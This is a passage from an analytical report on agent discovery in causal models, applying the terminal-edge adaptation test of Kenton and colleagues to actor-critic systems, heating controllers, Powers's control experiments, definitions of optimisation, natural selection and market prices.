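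Agents are not the only exception. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that a mechanism may change in response to past exposures or internal regulatory feedback, and recommends treating the independence of mechanisms as an approximation. Drug tolerance is a plausible example. Such dependence does not always break Assumption 4, but regulation that works through its own effects might, because cutting off those effects would also stop the response.

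Assuming independence by default is therefore sensible for rocks and pipes, where false positives were already unlikely, but much less safe for organisms, markets and systems that learn, which people most want to test.

### The actor and the critic

The procedure can correct a diagram whose author forgot an agent, even without experiments. In Christiano's puzzle about the actor-critic design, the missing agent was the actor, which picks whichever action the critic rates highest.

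Suppose the actor can go left for a reward of 1 or right for a reward of 0. An accurate critic predicts 1 for left and 0 for right, and the actor goes left. Someone then changes how actions lead to states, so that going right earns the reward. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still goes left, because it is trained only to maximize the critic's prediction, which is still higher for left. There is therefore no direct arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy. If the critic is free to learn, its predictions change to 0 for left and 1 for right, so there is an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy. Another arrow runs from the critic's policy to the actor's, because the new predictions make the actor go right.

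| Arrow into a policy | Is it there? | Is it terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| State's mechanism → critic | Yes | No, the critic stops responding if the reward no longer depends on the state |
| State's mechanism → actor | No, the influence goes through the critic | |
| Mechanism of the actor's score (the prediction for its action) → actor | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism of the critic's score (the accuracy of that prediction) → critic | Yes | Yes |

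The graph has two unconnected terminal edges, so Algorithm 2 returns two agents. The faulty diagram had treated the actor as a chance variable. We can expose this mistake just by asking what the actor would do if its score worked differently.

Finding the second agent does not settle the safety question, though. The standard incentive analysis applies only to diagrams with one agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a version for several agents would have to be developed, which should capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic.

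The alternative is to use the coarser diagram with a single agent, for which the standard analysis gives the expected answer. Jørgensen and colleagues support this formally by proving that intervening in the two-agent model and then summarising the result gives the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention directly in the one-agent model. Leventov, working from a textbook version of the design, also settled on a single agent. In the online discussion, Kenton expected that this kind of simplification would usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, though not the number of agents, but had no results to show it.

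### The recommender and its user model

The recommender that developers reward for predicted clicks has a different problem. Its game graph labels everything correctly but leaves out something important. Algorithm 1 finds a terminal edge from the rule for predicted clicks to the recommender's policy, as expected, because the developers trained the recommender to maximise predicted clicks.

If the developers fitted the user model to records of past clicks, another arrow leads from the way people's opinions respond to posts into the rule for predicted clicks. Otherwise there may be no such arrow. A game graph cannot show an arrow of this kind. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analysis of incentives based on a game graph is trustworthy only when no mechanism except a decision's has an incoming arrow. They leave open whether the analysis could extend to other cases.

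The example also shows how a responsive mechanism can avoid being mistaken for a decision. The number of predicted clicks is clearly not a decision, yet the rule that produces it responds to how people react. The algorithm doesn't label it a decision because predicted clicks have no further effects in this model. Cutting off their effects therefore changes nothing, so the response continues and the arrow is not terminal. A mechanism that adapted through downstream effects could be mistaken for a decision.

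Leventov draws the system differently. He treats the user model as a mechanism that the developers learn from particular events, so he thinks arrows should lead from those events into it. Algorithm 1 rejects arrows of this type as errors. The algorithms cannot resolve this disagreement about which variables are mechanisms, because they take that classification as an input.

### Agents merged and agents missed

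Kenton and colleagues show two ways their procedure fails when Assumption 1 does not hold. One concerns the assistance game, a model of a robot helping a person whose preferences it does not know. The person knows their own preferences and makes two decisions. The robot observes what the person does and makes two decisions of its own. Both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, so the diagram contains a single shared utility.

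Terminal edges lead from that utility to all four decisions, so Algorithm 2 assigns the person's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. The same rule gives the right answer in another of the paper's examples, where one agent makes two decisions in succession and a human may override either of them. In that example, too, a single utility has terminal edges to more than one decision. The algorithm cannot distinguish one agent acting repeatedly from two agents with a common aim. The difference matters a good deal in the assistance game, because the robot may misunderstand what the person wants.

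Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what an agent remembers from one decision to the next might distinguish the two cases, but they leave this for later work. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching a utility to each agent as a mathematical function instead of placing it in the graph as a variable. Two agents can then care about the same thing, or want opposite things from it, without merging. But the analyst has to propose a utility and test it, whereas Algorithm 2 is meant to discover one.

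The other failure is a missed agent. For example, a beekeeper controls how much water reaches a neighbouring farm, and the farmer decides what to plant before the water arrives. The farmer's income depends on both the crop and the water, while the beekeeper's honey depends only on whether the farmer plants clover. The beekeeper's decision has no path to the honey because the crop is already planted when the water flows. Algorithm 2 identifies the farmer as an agent but labels the beekeeper's decision and the honey as chance variables.

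A beekeeper could still get more honey by adopting a policy of releasing plenty of water and letting the farmer find out about it, if that makes clover the best crop to plant. The beekeeper's policy then influences the farmer's policy, and this influence appears in the mechanised graph but not among the ordinary arrows. Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude agents who exploit it, since they require each agent to treat the other's policy as given. Jørgensen and colleagues define a different standard of rationality, for an agent that chooses assuming others will adapt to it, and the beekeeper is rational by that standard. Agents that influence others through their reputation are not unusual, and a procedure that overlooks them could miss some of the most capable agents.

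### A procedure or a clarification

Kenton and colleagues worked through all these examples by reasoning about what each system would do. They expected automatic discovery to be most feasible in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. Since then, other researchers have mostly borrowed the definition or taken a different approach. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* bases a table on the definition, grading a thermostat, a self-driving car, a robotic gripper, a language model and a human on how they choose actions, represent outcomes and adapt. The grades come from judgement and earlier literature, not from running the algorithms. Published runs of Algorithms 1 and 2 on measurements from a real system are hard to find.

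Jørgensen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a large experiment, though it addresses a related question. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility. They compared these predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

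| Voting system | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (charges voters for the effect of their vote on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents worked well for the first two systems, but for the third it was worse than not doing so. This shows that one can test a claim about agency by intervening and measuring what happens. But the researchers decided in advance which variables to treat as agents and what form their utilities took, both of which Algorithm 2 is supposed to determine.

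Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, later developed a rival method with others. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they describe the original algorithm as "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". They tested their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in a small simulated world and published the code. They also object that the original method never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. For example, the mouse's situation can be modelled with the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese labelled as mechanisms, or with the same causal structure and no variables labelled as mechanisms. The original algorithm finds an agent only in the first model, though the two are essentially the same.

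Ryan Carey had come to a similar view in the online discussion, writing that "we don't really have any full procedure for 'identifying agents'". Carey thought such a clear definition was valuable mainly because it showed how hard identifying agents is. Leventov went further and denied that Kenton and colleagues had a valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. In Leventov's view, a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and the only evidence for it is the behaviour of the variable it governs.

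In the same discussion, Everitt replied that the work was meant primarily as conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". Another commenter pointed out that the original paper repeatedly refers to experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that the reply had been worded too strongly. Everitt explained that it mattered that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this keeps people's thinking about agents grounded, but that no algorithm could yet list all the agents in an environment.

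The actor-critic example supports Everitt. Engineers know how both components learn, so they can work out the result of each intervention without performing it, and doing so exposed a real mistake. With an unfamiliar system, the modeller can only base a thought experiment on their own beliefs about how the parts would respond. If they wrongly believe that a mechanism would adapt, the algorithms will identify an agent that isn't there, and only an actual experiment could reveal the error.

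## Feedback and regulation without an agent

Regulators respond constantly to the effects of what they do, so an observer can easily take them for agents. A thermostat heats a cold room and stops when the room is warm, much as a person who wanted to be comfortable would. Some of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the resemblance was real and that purpose could be understood as a kind of feedback. Kenton and colleagues mention this view among earlier accounts of agency and say their own definition can be read as an alternative to it or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets the cyberneticists.

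### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not how the object works inside. It defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

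By this standard a clock has no purpose of its own, although its maker had one, because it does not move towards a final condition. A gun has none either, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose. Its distance from the target controls its steering through negative feedback, in which an error produces an action that reduces it. Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour controlled in this way "teleological". Philosophers had distrusted teleology because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects, but the torpedo's steering depends only on its present error.

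The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost every part of this. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving. He also noted that the essay never defines "correlation", which he took to mean any mutual relationship. On that reading, a clockwork toy that runs down against a table leg uses its own energy to reach a definite spatial relation to another object, so an observer may call the table leg its goal. Requiring negative feedback excludes the toy but not the thermostat. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

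Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In one of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, a car is following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of sensors and controls is driving. They also complained that Taylor had not explained what purpose is. Taylor accepted this and supplied an account based on belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. In 1917 Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, had similarly defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects.

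To find out whether a human driver or a simple homing mechanism is steering the car, one has to tamper with it. Suppose someone crosses the steering linkage, so that turning the wheel left sends the car right. A human driver would swerve, work out what had happened and start steering the other way, while a simple homing mechanism would turn further and further from the man. As with the two lawns, the two cars may be indistinguishable until someone makes the change.

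Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that the critics in this dispute had mainly attacked the black-box approach and the word "teleological", and that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback itself more or less on intuition.

### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, who hoped to rebuild psychology on control theory, had a practical way to find out what a system is regulating. In the basic experiment in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), a person holds a handle and watches a bar on a screen. The bar's position is the sum of the handle's position and a slowly changing random disturbance that the person cannot see. With practice, a person trying to keep the bar still can hold it to within about 2% of its full range by moving the handle almost exactly opposite to the disturbance.

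This produces odd correlations. For a version with three bars, *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) reports a typical correlation of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance, but only about 0.1 between the handle and the bar under control. A researcher who relied on these correlations would conclude that the person was responding to the disturbance and ignoring the bar, even though the person can see only the bar.

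Powers's test avoids this mistake by looking for a variable that is steadier than it should be:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how much that variable would fluctuate if the system's actions and the outside disturbances were unrelated.
3. Measure how much it actually fluctuates.
4. If it is much steadier than expected, prevent the system from sensing it and check that the control stops.

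Powers tried this with four bars, all moved by one handle, and asked people to hold any one of them still. A stability factor compares a variable's expected and actual fluctuation. It is zero for a variable that nobody is controlling and negative for one that is unexpectedly steady. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen bar. For the others it was between −1 and 1 on short runs and came close to zero over ten minutes. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard made the person lose control of it, while covering the others made no difference.

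The rock in the pipe fails the test. The flow stays at zero when the water pressure rises, but the rock does nothing different to keep it there, and it has no sensor to cover. The thermostat passes because it keeps the room near the set temperature on a sunny day by running the heater less, and it can no longer do this if its sensor is insulated from the room.

Passing the test is good evidence of regulation, but the experimenter has to guess the right variable. With the same handle and four bars, people could control at least 16 different things, such as the gap between two bars or whether three of them formed a straight line. The experimenter can also use the test to find the level at which a system holds a variable, but not where that level came from. Powers calls such a level a purpose when an organism sets it internally, and contrasts it with the setting on an artificial controller,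 which a user chooses.

The more serious limitation for agent detection concerns changes in behaviour. A rat that keeps its food intake at two pellets a minute will press a lever 20 times a minute if each pellet takes 10 presses, and 40 times if each takes 20. It acts differently when its actions have different consequences, so it seems to have adapted its policy. Powers derives this pattern from a fixed control system and concludes that behaviour can change without any change in how it is organised.

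Another useful experiment would be to disconnect the lever and deliver one pellet a minute whatever the rat does. A system that just presses harder whenever it is underfed will keep pressing, but one that presses because pressing brings food will eventually stop. Powers's test does not include this step, but the terminal-edge test of Kenton and colleagues does.

### Three controllers

Three heating controllers show what the step adds. The first comes from Kenton and colleagues, and the other two were worked out for this report from their published definitions.

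**A fixed thermostat.** Someone rebuilds the heater so that it cools the room instead. On a cold day the thermostat switches it on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The rule connecting the reading to the switch is the same as before, so there is no arrow from the heater's mechanism to the thermostat's, and without an arrow there is nothing to label terminal. The method finds no agent, unless the modeller counts the thermostat's designers as part of the system. (The experimenter has to measure the right thing, however. Someone who recorded only how often the heater was on would see this change and might mistake it for a change of rule.)

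**An integrating controller.** This controller sends a heating command c, between 0 and 1, and keeps it fixed for one trial. The heater produces an amount of heat h equal to c, and the outside warmth d adds to it, so the room's temperature is T = h + d. The target is 0.8. After each trial the controller corrects its command by half the remaining error:

new c = c + 0.5 × (0.8 − T)

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the controller uses the nearer limit. It is an integrating controller because its command adds up past errors. The controller starts at 0.5 in every experiment.

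The object-level arrows run from the command to the heat and from the heat to the temperature. The outside warmth d is part of the temperature's mechanism. Kenton and colleagues measure a rule after learning has finished, so the controller's mechanism is the command it settles on. If d is 0.3, the controller stays at 0.5, which gives a temperature of exactly 0.8. If d is 0.5, the room is too warm, and the command falls to 0.4, 0.35, 0.325 and eventually 0.3. The settled command depends on d, so there is an arrow from the temperature's mechanism to the controller's.

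For this arrow to be terminal, the response must persist when the temperature's downstream effects are removed, and it must disappear when the command has no effect. The temperature has no downstream effects in this model, so the arrow meets the first condition. To test the second, suppose the experimenter holds the heat at 0.4 whatever the command. With d at 0.3, the temperature is stuck at 0.7, and the controller adds 0.05 to its command after every trial until the command reaches 1. With d at 0.5, the temperature is stuck at 0.9, and the command falls to 0. The controller still responds to d although its command has no effect, so the algorithm removes the terminal label.

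The other arrow into the controller's mechanism comes from the heater. If the heater becomes half as strong, the controller must double its command. But a terminal edge requires the heat to matter for its own sake, and here it doesn't, because the controller stops responding to changes in the heater once the temperature no longer depends on the heat. The system therefore has no terminal edge and no agent.

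**A trial-and-error controller.** The third controller has the same heater, target and starting command. In each round it runs one trial at its current command and another at a command 0.1 higher or lower. If the second trial ends closer to the target, the controller keeps the new command. Otherwise, including in a tie, it goes back to the old one.

With d at 0.3 the command stays at 0.5, and with d at 0.5 it gradually falls to 0.3, as it does with the integrating controller. The arrow from the temperature's mechanism is present, and it remains when the temperature's downstream effects are removed, because the temperature has none. When the experimenter again holds the heat at 0.4, the error is 0.1 for both values of d and for every command the controller tries. Every comparison is a tie, so the command stays at 0.5. The same is true at any other constant level of heat. The command no longer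 responds to d, so the arrow keeps its terminal label, and the algorithm labels the command a decision and the temperature a utility.

| Experiment | Integrating controller settles at | Trial-and-error controller settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heater, d = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normal heater, d = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Heat held at 0.4, d = 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heat held at 0.4, d = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed heater (h = 1 − c), d = 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

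In ordinary use, these two controllers settle at practically the same point. They behave differently when the command is cut off from the heat, because the integrating controller reacts to an error signal even when its command has no effect, while the trial-and-error controller reacts only to differences that its own commands make. They also behave differently when the heater is reversed. When the room is too warm, the integrating controller lowers its command, which produces more heat, and the temperature ends up at 1.5. The trial-and-error controller moves to 0.7 and hits the target.

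The result for the trial-and-error controller depends on the heat being constant during the cut. Suppose the experimenter instead sets the heat to 0.3 or 0.5 at random. With d at 0.4, the error is always 0.1 and the command does not change. With d at 0.3, the error is sometimes 0 and sometimes 0.2, so in a quarter of its comparisons the controller measures a lower error by chance and keeps the new command. The command therefore drifts when d is 0.3 but not when d is 0.4. This counts as a response to d, so a strict reading of the algorithm would remove the terminal label. To keep the label under random heat, the controller would need to average the error over very many trials before accepting or rejecting a change.

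### A false positive or a minimal agent?

The algorithm labels the third controller an agent, which can look like a mistake. The controller takes only a few lines of code. It remembers a command and compares two errors, but it has no model of the room and no expectations about what a command will do. Perry's definition would exclude it, as would Taylor's on most readings. It also cannot always find the best command. Suppose a heater gives less heat as the command rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then much more beyond that. In a cold room, a controller that starts at 0.5 and moves in steps of 0.1 will never get past the dip. The correctness theorem of Kenton and colleagues assumes that agents always find the best policy, so it does not cover this controller.

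The label also depends on what the controller does when its actions make no difference. A modified version could respond to such a tie by raising the command if the room is cold and lowering it if the room is warm. With a working heater, it would reach 0.5 and 0.3 as before, and it would also work with the reversed heater. But with the heat held constant, it would drift to 1 or 0, as the integrating controller does, and would no longer count as an agent. It seems implausible that how the device breaks ties could determine whether it has a goal.

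The third controller, however, meets the definition. It settles on a command because of that command's effect on the temperature, and it would settle on another if the effects were different. Unlike the other two, it also recovers when the heater is reversed. It learns in much the same way as Kenton and colleagues' lever-choosing program, which also has a terminal edge. A mouse that learns by trial and error on the ice may not be doing anything more sophisticated, so anyone who rejects the controller as an agent because it does not look ahead should be prepared to reject that mouse too.

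The case for calling the controller a minimal agent is stronger if "agent" means only something that adapts because of its effects. Under that definition, detecting the controller as an agent is correct. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the word that the device can plan, or that it would pursue its target in ways its makers had not thought of. The experiments support neither inference, since the controller can only raise or lower one number. Natural selection, which also keeps changes that happen to work, raises a similar question on a much larger scale.

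### Loops, steps and timescales

The examples above divide time into trials, but a real room has no trials. The heater warms the air while the air acts on the sensor, so a graph of the heater and the temperature would have arrows in both directions. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanisms but not among object-level variables. To use their method, a modeller has to unroll the loop into time steps, so that the heater affects the temperature, the temperature affects the heater at the next step, and every arrow points forward in time.

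Powers shows that unrolling can give badly wrong answers, however short the steps. The strength of a loop is its gain, which measures how much of a change comes back after going round once. For people holding a bar still, Powers estimated a gain of about −30 or stronger. If a model computes the full reaction to an error, then the full effect of that reaction, and then the next reaction, a displacement of 1 becomes −30 and then 900. Real people hold the bar steady, because a hand takes time to move. Powers's remedy is to let the output move only a fraction K of the way to its new value at each step. With a gain of −30, each step then multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − 31K:

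| K | Deviation is multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | Swings grow without limit |
| 2/31 (about 0.065) | −1 | Swings continue forever |
| 1/31 (about 0.032) | 0 | Settles in one step |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | Settles gradually |

Shorter steps therefore approach continuous motion only if K shrinks with them. Whenever the model settles, it settles at the same value, so a modeller who cares only about the final state can skip the steps and solve the loop as simultaneous equations. But those equations don't show whether the system would ever reach that value. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots further with each correction, and compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. If the integrating controller corrected by more than twice the error instead of half the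 error, the slightest disturbance would set it swinging back and forth, and an experimenter would have no settled command to measure.

A loop can also have more than one resting point, whereas Kenton and colleagues assume that the equations of their models have a unique solution. With the heater reversed and d at 0.5, the integrating controller can rest at 0, 0.7 or 1. It stays at 0.7 only if it starts exactly there, and otherwise moves to 0 from slightly below or to 1 from slightly above. An experimenter who always starts the controller at 0.5 will see only one of these resting points and may mistake it for the controller's fixed response to a reversed heater.

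The choice of timescale can change whether the method finds an agent. The trial-and-error controller counted as an agent because all its learning took place between trials. Suppose a modeller instead makes each trial a week long, includes every command and temperature within the week as a separate variable, and resets the controller at the start of each week. Each command then follows from the earlier commands and temperatures by a fixed rule, which is to keep the last adjustment if it helped. Reversing the heater changes the commands but not this rule, so no arrow leads into the rule and the method finds no agent, even though the device and its behaviour are the same as before. The method would also find no agent in a mouse with a fixed way of learning if the modeller included its whole training in a single trial.

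People may be the clearest example of a system that adapts on several timescales. In Powers's experiment, a person's handle movements over a one-minute run looked like the output of an integrating controller. If someone secretly disconnected the handle for two seconds, the person would probably push harder and harder while the bar no longer responded, and so fail the terminal-edge test. If the handle stayed disconnected for a few minutes, the same person would stop pushing and complain that it was broken.

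## Optimisation without an agent

A trial-and-error controller finds a good setting by keeping the changes that work. Natural selection, markets and soap films also produce results that look chosen, and people commonly say that all of them optimise something. Whether any of them contains an agent depends partly on what "optimise" means, which researchers have not settled. One group counts finding an exact definition among its core problems. Its page *Defining optimization* notes that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it.

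### Moving towards a target

Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system, which Kenton and colleagues list among earlier accounts of agency, applies to a whole physical system. An optimising system tends to move from any of a wide range of configurations, called its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

A ball rolling in a bowl is an example of optimisation without an agent. It ends up at the bottom wherever in the bowl it starts, even if someone flicks it on the way down.

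Some computer programs qualify too. One of Flint's examples finds the square root of 2, which is a root of x² − 2 = 0. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)²:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the program needs more or fewer steps but usually reaches the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. It recovers only from a limited range of values, though. Starting from 1 or 10, it reaches √2, but from −1 it reaches −√2, and from 30 each step overshoots by more than the last.

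A tree grows towards full size whether it starts as a seed, starts as a sapling, or has lost half its branches. Full-grown trees vary, but they make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the same atoms.

Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. The rock in the pipe does not qualify either. It holds water back, but if someone pours water on the far side, that water has no tendency to return.

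The definition allows for degrees. If someone builds a low wall across the bowl, the ball stops behind it, whereas a robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The bowl with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance. (It also has a new weakness, since one changed bit in the robot's memory may disable it.)

Here we would naturally call the robot the optimiser and the ball the thing it optimises. A tree has no such division. Even its DNA is not clearly the optimiser, because DNA does nothing without the cell around it, and altering it in a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth. Flint concludes that there is often no answer to which part does the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues see this as an open question in the proposal, because drawing a game graph requires knowing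 which variables are decisions.

Flint's disturbances also differ from the changes in the adaptation test. Flicking the ball or opening a window in a heated room alters an object-level variable, whereas the adaptation test alters the rules that govern such variables. A thermostat can still regulate the temperature when a window is open, but not when the heater has been changed to cool the room. It can therefore be part of an optimising system without being an agent.

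### Redirecting the target

Flint suggested a further property that might come closer to agency. Some systems keep optimising after a microscopic change, but for a different target. For example, altering a few memory cells in a robot carrying a vase can make it take the vase to another room. A change that small won't move the resting place of a ball in a steep valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Kenton and colleagues call this property redirectability, but object that it is unclear how it could be used to identify the decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes.

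This objection is a little hasty, because smashing the robot changes the outcome without redirecting the system. A redirected system would reach its new target from many starting points and recover from disturbances. A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Turning a thermostat's dial redirects it perfectly, but the dial is not a decision, and a thermostat with a dial copes no better with a reversed heater than one without. Requiring the change to be tiny doesn't help much, because the slightest tilt of a nearly flat dish gives a ball a new resting place.

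MacDermott and colleagues keep the idea as one of several dimensions of agency and call it retargetability. They propose to measure it by testing which changes to a system's utility the system adapts to. Running this experiment requires already knowing which variable is the utility.

### Judging by results

A simpler definition considers only results, and says that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or its parts were scrambled. In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples.

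Without a cap, the water in a bottle would spill or evaporate, so by this definition the cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in. One could exclude the cap because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser.

That reply does not work for Filan's other example, the human liver, because the liver is complicated. If a person's liver failed, they would be unable to work and would soon run out of money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make them much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver, which breaks down toxins and makes proteins, optimises a bank balance.

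The adaptation test gives the answer Filan wants in both cases. If an employer guarantees someone's salary for life, whatever their health, their income no longer depends on their liver, but the liver works as before. Similarly, a bottle cap doesn't grow to fit a wider bottle.

A results-based definition can also miss an optimiser. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go competently while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, so by the results-based definition Filan is not optimising for a win. A commenter replied that someone who cared only about their side winning should let the champion play, so Filan must want something slightly different, such as winning alone. The commenter admitted that, unless goals have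 to be simple, this kind of reply makes anything count as an optimiser of whatever it happens to do. The adaptation test counts Filan as optimising for a win without reinterpreting Filan's goal, because Filan would play different moves after learning that the lower score now won, whoever was standing behind.

### Selection and control

Another approach is to look inside the system. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible plans, actions or the like according to some objective. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* quotes a fuller definition that also requires the system to represent the objective explicitly. The definition excludes the bottle cap, but also plants.

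Demski objects that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process generates candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs a good one. Trying a bad candidate only wastes time. In *control*, the process follows a single path and every step affects the outcome. A heat-seeking missile cannot visit ten places and then choose the best. *Control vs Selection*, an essay on Demski's distinction, points out that someone who could teleport anywhere and back could find the same target by selection.

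The difference affects how optimisation can be measured. Demski discusses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to measure optimisation by how small a target a process hits within the space of possibilities. If a search returns the best of 1,024 candidates, a random draw would do as well one time in 1,024, so the search achieves 10 bits of optimisation (2¹⁰ = 1,024). For a missile, someone first has to decide which other flights were possible, and the result depends on that decision.

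Neither selection nor control is the same as agency. A chess program controls the course of a game by searching among moves, but Demski thinks that systems become agent-like at some point before they contain a search. Natural selection is Demski's example of powerful selection, although it also resembles control because it has no trial period before the results count. Demski suggests that "selection" and "control" may describe ways of analysing a system more than types of system.

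### Natural selection in the adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* does not analyse natural selection, but its definitions are precise enough to apply to it. Suppose the animals in a species have either thick or thin fur, which their offspring inherit. Fur affects how warm an animal is, and warmth affects how many offspring it has, so the object-level arrows run from fur to warmth to offspring. The share of animals with thick fur after many generations serves as the policy. The climate is part of the mechanism for warmth.

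Suppose thick-furred animals in a cold climate leave 10% more offspring than thin-furred ones. The ratio of thick-furred to thin-furred animals then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If the numbers start equal, the ratio reaches 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, after 50 generations, so more than 99% of the animals have thick fur. If a hot climate gives thin fur the same advantage, more than 99% end up with thin fur.

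The mechanism for offspring is how warmth affects breeding. If an experimenter lets only the coldest animals breed, thin fur spreads even in a cold climate, so there is an arrow from this mechanism to the share of thick fur. Offspring have no further effects within the model, so the arrow meets the first condition for a terminal edge. To cut off the effects of fur, the experimenter fits every animal with the same heated jacket. Fur then makes no difference to warmth, so no breeding rule based on warmth favours thick or thin fur. The arrow is terminal because the share of thick fur no longer responds to the mechanism.

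The arrow from the climate is not terminal, because the climate stops affecting fur once the experimenter gives every animal the same number of offspring. Algorithm 2 therefore finds one agent, with fur as its decision and reproduction as its utility.

The share of thick fur still changes when fur has no effect. In a small population, chance eventually makes every animal thick-furred or every animal thin-furred. Without new mutations, the probability that thick fur takes over equals its starting share under any of these breeding rules, so an experimenter who repeats the experiment many times and lets each run finish will find no response to the rule. But a rule that lets fewer animals breed makes this random drift faster, so an experimenter who stops early could see a response and, on a strict reading, remove the terminal label. Drift is an example of a mechanism settling on a value without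 optimising anything, in which case there is no decision to find. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a thesis on systems that learn, makes this general point.

Like the trial-and-error controller, natural selection falls outside the correctness theorem because it does not always find the best policy. According to Wilson's review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness. Suppose that animals with two different versions of a gene have an average fitness of 1, and animals with two matching copies have 0.9. A population consisting only of the first type would average 1, but when these animals breed with each other, half their offspring have matching copies, so the population settles at an average of 0.95.

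The four tests disagree about most of the small cases:

| Case | Reaches a small target and recovers | Better result than without it | Searches by a stored objective | Adapts to consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in the pipe | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mouse that learns on the ice | Mostly | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Natural selection | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes |
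| Trained policy, after freezing | Usually | Yes | Depends on what it learned | No |

### A market price

The verdict on a market price depends on how the price comes about. Suppose a town's baker makes 40 loaves a day, and customers want 100 − 10p loaves at a price of p coins. At 6 coins, they want 40. After a bad harvest the baker makes only 30, and the price that matches demand to supply rises to 7 coins.

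The price might follow a fixed formula:

new p = p + 0.05 × (loaves wanted − loaves baked)

The price reaches 6 coins in a normal year and 7 in a bad one. To cut off the effects of the price, the town introduces rationing, and customers take 35 loaves whatever the price. With 40 loaves there is a surplus, and the price falls to zero. With 30 there is a shortage, and the price climbs until it hits a ceiling. The price still responds to the harvest although it no longer affects anything, so the arrow from the harvest is not terminal. The customers' demand matters only through the shortage, so the arrow from demand isn't terminal either. Like the integrating controller, the formula is not an agent.

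The baker might instead try slightly different prices and keep whichever brings in more money. Takings are also highest at 6 coins when there are 40 loaves and at 7 coins when there are 30. But if the town collects the takings and pays the baker a fixed wage, every price earns the baker the same amount, so the baker has no reason to change it. When the baker sets prices this way, the price is a decision, the takings are a utility, and the baker is the agent.

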